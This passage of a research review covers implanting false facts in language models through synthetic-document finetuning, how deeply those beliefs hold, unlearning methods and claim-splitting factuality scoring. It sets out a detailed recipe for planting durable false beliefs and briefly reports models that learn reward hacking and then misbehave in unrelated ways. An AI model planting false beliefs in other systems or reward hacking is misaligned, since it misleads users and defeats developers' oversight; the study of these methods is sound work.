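1. A language model lists types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, and then thinks up specific documents of each type.
2. It writes the documents, criticises them and revises them.
3. The researchers mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and train Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on the mixture.

The generated documents average about 500 tokens, so the model reads some 20 million tokens about one false fact. Generating them costs about $80.

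For the comparison with prompting, the researchers had a model write 20 persuasive prompts for each fact and used the best one. For AlphaEdit, they turned every clause of the description into a separate edit, so the edits also included the surrounding details.

### Belief depth

Slocum and colleagues define belief depth as the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. They measure it in three ways:

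- Generality: the model uses the fact in tasks where it matters only indirectly.
- Robustness: the model keeps to the fact when someone challenges it or tells it to think again.
- Internal representation: the model's activations for the false statement resemble its activations for true ones.

To test how generally the model applied the cake fact, Slocum and colleagues asked it to write code for a smart oven, advise on temperature safety in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They chose the budget task because a hotter oven wears out at a different rate. Another language model then judged whether each answer fitted the false description or the truth, and the researchers discarded unclear answers.

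Models trained on documents usually applied the false facts in all three kinds of task, as did models with the fact in their prompt. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not. The documents were all in English, but training on them also changed answers to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, which many edits to single statements do not do.

When challenged, models trained on documents held to a false fact more firmly than models given it in a prompt. One false fact was that Kansas voters had passed a 2022 amendment removing abortion protections from the state constitution, which they had actually rejected. The researchers told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. The model trained on documents still answered that the amendment had passed, while the prompted model gave the true result. Models trained on documents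 also held to most of their false facts during a four-turn debate with another model that pointed out contradictions.

Longer reasoning made little difference. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, on six of the false facts and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. It switched between the false claim and the true one during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one answer about cakes, it wrote that 350°F is common advice but gave 450°F as its final answer.

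The trained models gave up their false facts much more often when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth than in response to argument. But a search result supporting the falsehood also swayed the original model, so the effect probably reflects a general tendency to accept search results.

The comparison puts AlphaEdit at somewhat of a disadvantage, because it works best on short statements. An edit about the Kansas vote needs context for the model to connect it to the rest of the story, but including that context makes the key that AlphaEdit edits noisy. The results show that AlphaEdit is bad at installing a whole story, but training on documents may have a smaller advantage when the edit simply changes a city.

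### Whether the model is only playing along

A model might give answers that fit a false fact without treating it as true. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that if simple prompting is enough to score well on a test of belief, this counts against the test. The objection applies to the generality results, where prompting did well, and to the standard internal test, which uses a probe. A probe is a simple classifier, trained here to separate activations for true and false statements. It classified most of the false facts as true whether they came from documents or from a prompt.

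Prompted models tended to fail the challenges, which partly answers the objection. Slocum and colleagues also put models in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm. A model told to pretend that a fact was true often stopped pretending, at least for moderately plausible facts, while a model trained on documents kept to the falsehood more often.

Training a model to pretend that false facts are true also has a different result from training it on false documents. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on conversations in which its instructions labelled the facts false and told it to act as if they were true. The model stopped giving the false answers once they removed the instructions. By contrast, when every training document began with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, the warning weakened the model's belief in only the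 most implausible facts.

None of this rules out role-play completely. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether a model holds an implanted belief is essentially the same problem as checking whether it holds any other belief, and that a model may still express the implanted belief only in some contexts.

### Plausible and implausible facts

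Slocum and colleagues sorted their false facts into four classes. Two of the classes depend on the model's cutoff, the date when its original training data ends. The table shows the results of training on documents. The last column gives the share of facts that a stricter probe failed to identify as false.

| Class | Example | Used in practical tasks | Survives a request to find the error | Undetected by the stricter probe |
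|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually | Usually | All |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually | Usually | 3 of 5 |
| Subtle falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually | Usually | None |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Less often | Often not | None |

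Success in the first row means little because the model's training data contained nothing that contradicted these claims, and the true events were often so surprising that the original model already favoured the false versions.

At the other extreme, the model trained on inverse-cube gravity used the false law to solve physics problems, and the law affected its estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers showed the model a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong with the text, it identified the law as false. The documents had apparently added a new answer without removing the old one, and which answer the model gave depended on how the question was worded. An edited model that answers both Rome and Paris poses the same problem for the content claim.

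The old answer probably survives because so much else the model learned supports it. The model was trained on countless texts about orbits, tides and spacecraft that assume an inverse-square law, and 40,000 documents can't undo everything it learned from them. Few other facts depend on where Dustin Johnson plays golf. The results fit this explanation but don't establish it, because the classes don't separate how unlikely a fact is from how many other facts it affects. The cake temperature is also classed as egregious, although few other facts depend on it, and it held up well in the reasoning tests.

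The original model's probabilities predict how well the documents will work better than the four classes do. Slocum and colleagues gave the model questions with one true and one false answer and recorded the probability it assigned to the false one. On most tests, this probability accounted for about 60% of the variation between facts (r² ≈ 0.6).

For the stricter probe, they used documents to implant 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics that the documents did not cover. They trained the probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. Including implanted true facts kept the probe from succeeding just by detecting which topics came from generated documents.

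Even so, detecting a false fact with a probe doesn't prove that the model represents it as false. The generated documents used words such as "surprising" and "unexpected" far more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe seemed to rely partly on features for what is normal and what is hypothetical. It may have detected the documents' tone instead of their falsity.

A later experiment suggests that old associations can still influence a model after its statements have changed. Reward hacking is when a model exploits flaws in its training tasks to score well without doing what the developers intended, and models that learn to do it can start to misbehave in unrelated ways. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained models on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, and the models then described it favourably. But when these models learned to reward hack, they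 still began to misbehave in unrelated ways. Presenting the hacking as acceptable during that later training did prevent this. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can reliably add new associations but have unpredictable effects when they must override existing ones.

### False facts the model has never trained on

Training a separate model for each false fact is slow. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to accept any fact placed in a special tag. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, and put the relevant fact in the tag before each document. They then filled the tag with facts that had not appeared in training.

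On simple questions, the original model accepted 9% of the new facts. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 other facts and to 86% after 10,000. Some of these answers cited the tag as their source, as a model would if it were merely following instructions. Excluding these answers, the rates were about 54% after 100 facts and 76% after 4,000.

The number of different facts mattered more than the number of documents about each. With 40 training facts, going from 100 to 500 documents per fact raised the rate of acceptance without citing the tag from 28% to only 32%.

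Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs that the model internally represented the new facts as false. They used a method that translates the vectors in the middle layers into the words those vectors make more likely, and counted words such as "wrong" among the top ten. At the end of the tag, the original model averaged 0.53 such words for false facts and 0.007 for true ones. After training, the averages were 0.013 and 0.010. But training also cut the count for false statements outside the tag, from 1.74 to about 0.3, so part of the drop was not specific to facts in the tag.

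These beliefs are weaker than those from training on documents about the fact itself. When a user objected twice, the model kept to the tagged fact in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model, but models trained on a single fact did so more often. In the larger Qwen3.6-27B, acceptance reached about 90%, but at most 20% of answers accepted the fact without citing the tag, so the model was mostly following the tag.

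The smaller model had not been trained on documents about the new facts, yet it drew consequences from them and used them in tasks. A model can work out many consequences when it answers, so applying a false fact widely is not enough to show that training has changed the related facts it stores.

### What else the documents change

Training on documents also made models bring up the implanted topic in conversations where it didn't belong. Including the web pages and starting each document with a marker greatly reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it. Irrelevant mentions could also inflate the generality scores. For example, a model trained to believe that traders unconsciously favour prices based on Fibonacci numbers mentioned this when estimating the tuition income of graduate programmes. The answer counts as using the fact, but the model may just have been prone to bringing it up.

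Training on a false fact can also affect how a model judges truth in general. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether people, places and things were real. After training on documents about one false fact, models gave invented names, such as the mineral "orrenite", an average probability of 34% of being real, up from 1% in the original model. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports a related effect in Llama 3 8B. The gap between a probe's scores for plainly true and plainly false statements, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78, depending on the false fact. Training on airline conversations left the gap unchanged, but training on mathematics reduced it to 0.75, so the false content may not be the only cause.

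### Connected facts or a large amount of varied text

Several experiments changed one part of the method at a time, and their results count against the simplest versions of two explanations for why training on documents works. One explanation is that a model's knowledge behaves like Quine's web of belief, so a fact changes only when related facts change too. The other is that 20 million tokens of varied text can teach a model almost anything, whether or not the facts in the text are connected.

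Training can greatly change a model's belief in one fact without increasing its belief in related statements. *What happens when you train models on false facts* used a probe to measure belief in a false fact and in statements that the fact should have made more likely. In Llama 3 8B, documents about cakes raised the probability of the false fact from 0.09 to 0.47, but the probability of the related statements went from 0.47 to 0.45. The model had only half accepted the false fact, so the related statements might have changed later. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the related statements did rise, from 0.48 to 0.75, but beliefs that should have stayed the same changed as well.

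AlphaEdit's failure supports the same conclusion, since it received the whole description, clause by clause. Changing the neighbouring facts along with the fact itself was not enough. Giving it more rewordings of each clause didn't consistently help either, so the advantage of documents doesn't come from repetition alone.

Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of variety by keeping the number of documents at 40,000 and changing how many different instructions they used to generate them. With the fewest instructions, every document was a paraphrase of the original description. These paraphrases worked about as well as varied documents on direct questions but much less well on indirect tasks. A model trained on a large volume of text that repeats one connected account can therefore learn to answer direct questions about a fact without learning to use it widely.

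The number of documents matters most for implausible facts. Models typically began to give false answers after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and adding more continued to strengthen belief in egregious facts. For plausible facts, repeating a much smaller set of documents worked almost as well. But for the false claim that programmers commonly use an "ignore below" comment to make reviewers skip code, replacing 40,000 documents with repeated passes over 2,000 cut belief from 80% to 50%.

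Documents also worked better when they agreed with the description and stated its claims directly, while realism mattered little. This could mean the model needs a coherent set of connected facts, or only that contradictory documents partly cancel each other out.

The change to the weights can be very simple. Slocum and colleagues normally trained small added tables and left the original weights frozen. They got strong results even when they restricted each addition to a single column multiplied by a single row, the same form as a ROME edit. This took ten passes through the documents instead of one. These additions can be spread across many layers, so they aren't equivalent to one ROME edit, but the result makes it less likely that training on documents works by rewriting many separate records.

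Variety explains more of the results than volume or connectedness alone, but varied documents differ both in their wording and in the consequences they describe. To separate these two effects, researchers could train one model on documents that state only the cake temperature, in thousands of different settings, and another on equally varied documents that also work out what it means for ovens, recipes and safety. If both models gave a bakery the same advice, the training text would not need to include the neighbouring facts. The egregious facts would still give the web explanation some support, because the model's existing knowledge seems to limit how firmly it can learn them.

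## Removing facts and testing what remains

Editing a model or training it on false documents gives it a new answer to a question, while unlearning is meant to leave it with no answer. Unlearning is harder to check than an edit because a model that no longer answers the question may have lost the fact or may only have stopped stating it.

### A model that never saw the material

Unlearning is usually judged against a model that never had the knowledge. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) divides the training data into a forget set, the material to remove, and a retain set, everything else. The reference is a new model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Because training involves chance, for example in the starting weights, the same data can produce many slightly different models. Unlearning is exact if it produces each possible model with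 the same probability as retraining would, so matching answers on a list of test questions isn't enough. Approximate unlearning allows some difference under stated assumptions.

Developers can rarely compare a large model after unlearning with one retrained without the removed facts, because avoiding the cost of retraining is the main reason to use unlearning. Experimenters can make this comparison on a small scale by training a model on invented facts and keeping a copy that was not trained on them.

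The definition is also about removing documents, while many requests are to remove facts. Xu and colleagues point out that a fact may come from training records that nobody can identify. Nobody could list every web page from which a model might learn that the Eiffel Tower is in France.

Even a complete list of the sentences that state a fact might not be enough to remove it. Suppose someone removed every sentence that places the tower in France, but kept those that place the tower in Paris and Paris in France. A model retrained on the remaining text could still work out the country. An unlearned model that did the same would meet the standard of matching a retrained model, but it would not satisfy anyone who wanted the fact itself gone. Making a fact unavailable is therefore a different goal from removing the influence of certain documents, and it can require much more deletion.

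### A forgotten fact that follows from others

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, tested the second goal. They chose 200 facts that each of two models already affirmed, from a knowledge graph built largely from Wikipedia and Wikidata. They asked the models to judge each fact with "Yes", "No" or "Unknown", and measured uncertainty as the entropy of the three probabilities:

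H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃)

This is 0 when the model is certain and about 1.58 when all three answers are equally likely. The researchers counted a fact as known if "Yes" was the most likely answer and the entropy was at most 1. In one case, the fact to remove was that the property company Oxford Properties owns Brookfield Place in Toronto:

| Statement | Entropy before | Entropy after |
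|---|---|---|
| Oxford Properties owns Brookfield Place | 0.411 | 1.205 |
| Oxford Properties owns Brookfield Office Properties | 0.349 | 0.726 |
| Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place | 0.132 | 0.361 |

If we looked only at the first row, we would conclude that the model had lost the fact. But it still treats the other two statements as true, which together imply that Oxford Properties owns the building through another company.

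To measure how common this is, Wei and colleagues collected the related facts that each model still affirmed, in chains of up to three steps. Another language model then scored from 0 to 5 how well these facts supported the supposedly forgotten one. Taking related facts into account made unlearning look at least 20% less effective in most of the settings they tried, and over 30% less effective in more than half. One method reduced the score for Llama 3 8B by 96% when the score was based only on the target fact, but by 66% when it also included related facts. After unlearning with this method, only 14.5% of the model's answers about neighbouring facts stayed the same.

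These figures may overstate how much a person could recover. Wei and colleagues included whatever the model affirmed without checking whether it was true, so the link between the two companies could be an error. One chain that a human rater considered good evidence placed Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, inside Pineville, which is a town in that county. A chain with false steps can end at a true conclusion, but someone who didn't already know the conclusion would have little reason to trust it. But the search covered only nearby facts and short chains, so it probably missed some valid chains.

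### Deep unlearning and minimum cuts

Deep unlearning requires a model to lose both a fact and the means of inferring it. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines it using a confidence threshold. The model's confidence must fall to the threshold or below for the target fact and for at least one fact in every chain that supports it. For example, a model could infer that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings from Arthur being the father of both or from Molly being the mother of both. To forget that they are siblings, it would have to lose at least one of the facts linking Arthur to the two children and at least one linking Molly to them.

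As with contraction in belief revision, logic doesn't determine which facts to delete. Wang and colleagues choose them with a minimum cut, the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every route between two points on a graph. Each fact is weighted by the model's confidence in it, so the method tends to delete low-confidence facts.

Suppose the target is that the Eiffel Tower is in France, and the model holds six supporting facts:

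| Supporting fact | Confidence |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in Paris | 0.90 |
| Paris is in France | 0.95 |
| The Eiffel Tower is on the Champ de Mars | 0.60 |
| The Champ de Mars is in Paris | 0.70 |
| The Eiffel Tower was part of the 1889 World's Fair | 0.70 |
| The 1889 World's Fair took place in France | 0.80 |

Three chains lead from the tower to France:

1. Tower, Paris, France
2. Tower, Champ de Mars, Paris, France
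3. Tower, World's Fair, France

Deleting the three facts about the tower breaks all three chains, with a total weight of 0.90 + 0.60 + 0.70 = 2.20. But the first two chains both pass through "Paris is in France", so deleting that fact, with a weight of 0.95, breaks both. The lowest-weight fact in the third chain is the tower's link to the fair, at 0.70. The minimum cut deletes these two facts, for a total weight of 1.65. With this cut, a model that forgets the tower is in France also forgets that Paris is in France and that the tower was part of the fair.

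Most people would rather lose the three facts about the tower, since so much else depends on Paris being in France. Confidence is a poor measure of how much depends on a fact. If the penalty for deleting "Paris is in France" were 2 instead of 0.95, the minimum cut would remove the three facts about the tower. This method gives a definite answer, but someone still has to decide how much each fact matters, as Gärdenfors's ranking of beliefs also required.

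In practice, nobody has the complete graph, so the researchers ask the model for facts about the target's subject, follow the names in its answers, and decode its middle-layer vectors to find more names. A second model discards chains that don't support the target. The forget set contains the target and the facts in the cut, which any standard unlearning method can then remove.

Wang and colleagues tested this on relationships in the Harry Potter books, with 100 targets for each of two models. The table gives results for negative preference optimization, which trains a model to make the unwanted answers less likely than they were originally. "Chains weakened" is the average fall in confidence in each chain's weakest link. For this measure, a chain counts as fully broken if the model gets any of its facts wrong. "Neighbours kept" is the share of answers that stayed the same for nearby facts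 outside the chains.

| Facts deleted | Qwen3.5-27B: chains weakened | Qwen3.5-27B: neighbours kept | Gemma 4 31B: chains weakened | Gemma 4 31B: neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 79.4% | 88.9% | 56.8% | 89.7% |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 96.5% | 64.7% | 100% | 0% |
| Targets and minimum cut | 92.6% | 77.7% | 70.0% | 90.0% |

Gemma's score on a reasoning test also fell to zero, so its 100% reflects damage to the whole model rather than a successful removal. The minimum cut avoided this damage and weakened more chains than deleting the targets alone, although Qwen lost another 11 points of neighbouring knowledge.

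Deleting only the targets already weakened most of the chains, even though the score doesn't count the targets themselves. Some targets may have been links in the chains for others, since the researchers chose the facts with the most support. Unlearning also tends to spread to related facts. In a *UIPE* (2025) experiment, a model trained to unlearn only the target facts also forgot related ones, though the related facts eventually stopped fading. This spread helps with deep unlearning when it reaches supporting facts, but is otherwise a side effect. *FaithUn* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "superficial unlearning" for two failures, leaving connected facts in place and erasing irrelevant ones.

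A cut also can't break chains the search misses. For Gemma, the search found 1,376 valid chains, compared with 2,794 from a reference graph based on the books. For Qwen, the average score for chains weakened fell from 99% with 50 targets to 73% with 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search may have covered the additional targets less well.

### Well-connected facts

A minimum cut deals with facts that imply one another, but overlap in how a model represents facts can also connect them. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, found that whether well-connected facts are harder to remove depends on the unlearning method.

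Their framework, SKEB, uses a graph of names that appear together in a body of text. They built one from the Harry Potter books and another from Wikipedia articles on US senators. The entanglement score of a question is:

score = sum over the names in the question of (frequency × 0.85^distance)

A name's distance is the number of steps to the nearest of a chosen set of central names. A central name mentioned once adds 1, and a name two steps away adds 0.85², or about 0.72.

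The researchers compared two methods on four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. WHP, named after the paper *Who's Harry Potter?*, trains a model to continue text about the unwanted topic in a generic way. GA+KL uses gradient ascent, which is ordinary training in reverse, to make the right answers less likely, with a penalty for changing the model's other outputs. The table shows the correlation between a question's score and whether the model recalled the right answer:

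| Model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.39 to 0.51 |
| After WHP | 0.16 to 0.33 |
| After GA+KL | −0.25 to −0.14 |

Entangled facts seem harder to remove with WHP and easier to remove with GA+KL. Shah and colleagues suggest that WHP hides the answer but leaves the routes to the fact in place. GA+KL changes weights that many of the unwanted facts share, so removing the others also damages a well-connected fact.

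They also rewrote questions to raise or lower the score while asking about the same fact. Raising the score increased average recall from 0.11 to 0.69 after WHP but reduced recall from 0.13 to 0.04 after GA+KL. Lowering the score had the opposite effects. They take this as evidence that entanglement causes the difference.

But the score describes a question, not a fact inside the model. For one Harry Potter question, it ranged from 1.37 to 71.2 depending on the wording. A rewritten question with more names may contain more clues, which could explain the results for WHP. Extra clues wouldn't explain why recall fell after GA+KL, but that method may have trained the models to fail on text full of those names. Another of the study's comparisons doesn't fit the pattern, because the style of wording with the highest average score produced more recall after GA+KL than the original wording did in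 all eight combinations of topic and model. The reversal between the two methods is a real difference in behaviour, but indirect evidence about how the models represent the facts.

### Models with more and less separate biology

A more direct test is to change how much a model's representations overlap and then apply the same unlearning method. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) did this with a training technique called selective gradient masking.

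Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed the technique to make a body of knowledge removable. They reserve a small part of the network for it before training begins. To remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. Training then treats three groups of text differently:

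- Biology articles change only the reserved weights.
- For a sample of the other articles, the reserved weights are set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- The remaining articles train the whole network in the normal way.

After training, the developers set the reserved weights to zero permanently, which removes most of the biology.

The technique works even when some of the unwanted text has no label. In a test with children's stories in English and Spanish, Shilov and colleagues left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they removed the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text also seems to change mainly those weights.

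On Wikipedia, the technique removed more biology than leaving the biology articles out of training did, when both kept the same level of other knowledge. It needed about 5% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general performance. The largest model had only 254 million parameters, and the researchers measured how well it predicted text, not whether it could do biology tasks. The results show that developers can make something like the storage claim true of a whole subject by training for it, but not that ordinary training has this result.

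Wybitul and colleagues used the technique to vary entanglement and never deleted the reserved part. They trained six models, each with 254 million parameters, on Wikipedia. The forget set was biology, about 3.7% of the text. The models used selective gradient masking for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training, and ordinary training before that.

To check that this worked, they averaged each model's final-layer vectors over each passage and measured how far the biology passages were from the others. By all three measures they used, the distance grew with more masking, with the largest increase between 40% and 60%. Masking should not have separated two groups of non-biology articles, but these also moved apart, by a quarter to a third as much.

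The researchers then applied three unlearning methods to every model:

- Weighted gradient ascent makes biology text harder to predict, especially the words the model was most confident about, while training on other text as usual.
- Weight divergence regularization trains on other text while pushing the weights as far as possible from their original values. It doesn't use the biology text at all.
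- Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, scrambles the model's internal vectors when it reads biology and keeps them the same when it reads anything else.

RMU minimises a sum of two errors at one middle layer:

‖v(biology) − c u‖² + α‖v(other) − v₀(other)‖²

Here v is the model's current vector, v₀ is the vector before unlearning, u is a random direction, and c and α are constants. The first term pushes the vectors for biology text towards a meaningless target. The second penalises changes to the vectors for other text. In this experiment, RMU changed only the MLP weights in that layer and the two before it.

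Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. The researchers compared the models at the point where loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which means the typical probability of the correct next token had fallen by about a third. They measured how much loss on unrelated articles had risen by then. With weighted gradient ascent and with RMU, this rise was about 4 times smaller in the most disentangled models than in the most entangled one. With weight divergence regularization, it was about 1.3 times smaller.

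The evidence is strongest for weighted gradient ascent, where the models formed the same two groups as in the entanglement measurements. With weight divergence regularization, the differences between models were within the margin of error. RMU damaged unrelated knowledge so little that a fourfold difference was small in absolute terms, and the model with 20% masking did about as well as the most disentangled ones.

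Subjects close to biology, such as medicine and chemistry, are a harder test because the unlearning methods did nothing to protect them. With weighted gradient ascent, the damage to them was again about 4 times lower. Weight divergence regularization gave the same ordering of models, but the differences were again within the margin of error. RMU gave no clear ordering.

Wybitul and colleagues kept the data and the unlearning methods fixed, but they warn that changing how the models were trained may have altered more than entanglement. Localization is a likely example, since selective gradient masking is designed to concentrate knowledge in a few weights. Biology may therefore have been easier to remove from the disentangled models partly because it was stored in fewer weights. With that reservation, the experiment is the best evidence that the independence claim can hold to different degrees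 in different models, at least for whole subjects. It doesn't test whether someone could remove one fact about biology and keep the rest.

### Removal or obfuscation

A rise in loss doesn't show whether a model has lost its knowledge of biology or can no longer access it. Knowledge that unlearning appears to have removed often returns.

Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, use a model's uncertainty to distinguish removing a fact from obscuring it. If the fact is gone, the model should be about as unsure of the answer as one trained without it. Obfuscation adds false answers that compete with the true one, so the model gives a wrong answer confidently or still recognises the right one.

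They tested this with facts about real people, such as the German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach, who was born in Rantzau. A wrong answer to an open question could mean that the fact was removed or only obfuscated, so they also asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether Wattenbach was born in Rantzau, and multiple-choice questions with Rantzau among the options. The model should still tend to choose Rantzau if the fact was obfuscated, but should give the options about equal probability if it was removed.

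One method of removing facts about a person is to insert that person's name into passages about other people and train the model on them. This can also cause errors about other subjects. One model trained this way placed the German village of Rantzau in the state of New York.

Their alternative generates 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions about each target person and trains the model to give every option the same probability, while keeping its original answers about other people. The model then declined to answer 92.7% of open questions about the targets, although nobody had trained it on refusals. On the multiple-choice questions, its uncertainty was close to that of random guessing.

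This is weaker evidence of removal than it may seem. The multiple-choice test closely resembles the training, so a model could pass it by learning to spread its answers evenly. A model that had never read about Wattenbach also wouldn't give every option the same probability. It could guess from his name that he was born in a German-speaking country, and would prefer Rantzau to Geneva or Beijing. Xu and colleagues also note that a refusal alone does not establish that the knowledge is gone.

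Another approach is to look at the weights. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) identified vectors in MLP weights that seemed to encode particular concepts. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their use. When the researchers damaged the vectors directly, the associated knowledge was removed. Editing seems to have a similar weakness, since one mask could restore the old answers after many different edits.

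### Whether it helps to know where the knowledge is

If unlearning fails because it leaves the stored knowledge in place, targeting the weights that store it should help. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) proposes changing the layers that look up a fact instead of the later parts that turn it into an answer. Changing only the later parts leaves the fact in the running vector, where something else could still read it.

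Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested the general idea in models where they knew the right place. They used 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, with a tenth of them as the forget set. The experiment had three steps:

1. They trained a model on the retain set alone. This model is the yardstick, because it never saw the forget set.
2. They chose a random 10% of the MLP value vectors, which are the rows of weights that each neuron adds to the output, and taught the model the forget set by changing only those.
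3. They unlearned the forget set by changing either the same 10% or a different random 10%.

Knowing which weights had learned the facts made no significant difference with any of four unlearning methods on two models. The main score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines forgetting with retention, differed by an average of 0.004 to 0.018. The result held when one of the models was trained to imitate the reference model's MLP outputs layer by layer, so vague training goals don't explain it. Changing a different set of weights could apparently cancel what the first set had learned.

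Localization may matter more when the intervention affects less of the model. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) compared parts of a model that seemed to cause its answers about hazardous subjects with random parts of the same total size. At small and medium sizes, interfering with the seemingly causal parts generally reduced accuracy much more. At larger sizes, the difference shrank for several combinations of model and subject. Lee and colleagues allowed changes to a tenth of the value vectors, which may have been enough to make up for choosing the wrong ones.

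Neither result settles whether the knowledge was gone. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) examined which weights unlearning changes and whether the knowledge comes back. They trained models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, such as email addresses and driver's licence numbers. They divided the people into six groups and confined each group's details to its own 5% of the weights, chosen at random from most of the model. Three groups were to be unlearned (the forget set) and the other three kept (the retain set).

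They scored a method's precision as the chance that a weight holding unwanted details shows more sign of change than a weight elsewhere. Random changes would score 0.5. In the smaller model, the most precise of three existing methods scored 0.515 on email addresses, even though it made the model stop giving most of them. A simple method restricted to the correct weights scored 0.915, as expected. It made the model forget the addresses about as well, kept more of the other details, and let fewer of the addresses return.

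Lee and colleagues measured how well models forgot and retained knowledge immediately after unlearning, while Boglioni and colleagues also tested whether the forgotten knowledge returned. This difference may explain why their results seem to conflict, since changing the wrong weights could have hidden the knowledge and scored as well on Lee and colleagues' test as changing the right ones to remove it. However, Boglioni and colleagues' restricted method differed from the others in its training goal as well as its location, so location may not explain all of its advantage. The method also resisted the return of numerical details no better than the best existing method.

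Both experiments put the knowledge in a known place, which ordinary training doesn't do. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary models may not store memories in such limited parts of the network. For sensitive data, they suggest confining what the model memorises to particular weights during training, as selective gradient masking does, instead of trying to find it afterwards.

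## Scoring a text by splitting it into separate claims

Scoring a text by splitting it into separate claims evaluates only the text, so whether the method works is very weak evidence about how a model stores its knowledge.

### FActScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, developed the method on which most later ones build. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Judging whole sentences would hide this, so the researchers used smaller units:

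1. Split the text into atomic facts, which they define as short sentences that each convey one piece of information.
2. Check each one against a chosen source, such as Wikipedia.
3. Calculate the share that the source supports.

score = supported claims / all claims

If Wikipedia supports 21 of a biography's 35 claims, the biography scores 60%. A model's score is the average over all the prompts it answers.

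The method assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the pieces of information in the source don't conflict or overlap. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they meet these assumptions reasonably well. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, restates the assumptions.

FActScore tested three systems by asking them for biographies of 183 people. Annotators corrected an automatic split of each biography into claims, and a second group checked the claims. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, 71.5%. On a sample of the data, pairs of annotators agreed 88% to 96% of the time, but they were judging claims that someone else had already separated.

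Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers also automated the process. One language model splits the text, and another judges each claim, usually with passages from Wikipedia. For each system, the best automated version came within two percentage points of the human score. An accurate total doesn't require accurate individual judgements. ChatGPT was better than a smaller model at judging single claims, but most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported ones, so for two of the three systems its total was further from the human score than the total from the smaller model combined with a second check.

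A model can also raise its score by writing less. SAFE and VeriScore, two successors from 2024, address this by setting a target number of supported claims, K:

recall = supported claims / K, up to a maximum of 1

F1 = 2 × score × recall / (score + recall)

With K at 30, an answer with 9 supported claims out of 10 has a score of 0.90 but an F1 of 0.45. A longer answer with 27 supported claims out of 36 has a score of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.82.

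Researchers still use this procedure in 2026, usually with a language model doing the splitting. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) instructs its splitter to keep dates, quantities and negations, and counts an answer as faulty if any claim lacks support. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a manual check of 410 claims split automatically from 15 answers. Only one claim misrepresented its source answer, and 13 were hard to interpret without the surrounding text.

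### One biography, two scores

Faithful splits of the same text can still produce different scores. The following short biography has only one error, the year of birth, which should be 1832: "Gustave Eiffel was a French engineer. He was born in Dijon in 1834. His company built the Eiffel Tower in Paris for the 1889 World's Fair."

| Sentence | Coarse split | Fine split |
|---|---|---|
| First | French engineer (true) | French (true); engineer (true) |
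| Second | Born in Dijon in 1834 (false) | Born in Dijon (true); born in 1834 (false) |
| Third | Company built the tower in Paris for the 1889 fair (true) | Company built the tower (true); tower is in Paris (true); tower was for the 1889 fair (true) |
| Score | 2/3, or 67% | 6/7, or 86% |

A finer split can also lower the score. Suppose the second sentence said that Eiffel was born in Lyon in March 1834, which is wrong about the city, the month and the year. The coarse score would still be 67%, the same as with one error, but a split that separated all three details would give 5/8, or 62.5%.

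### Disagreement about what counts as one claim

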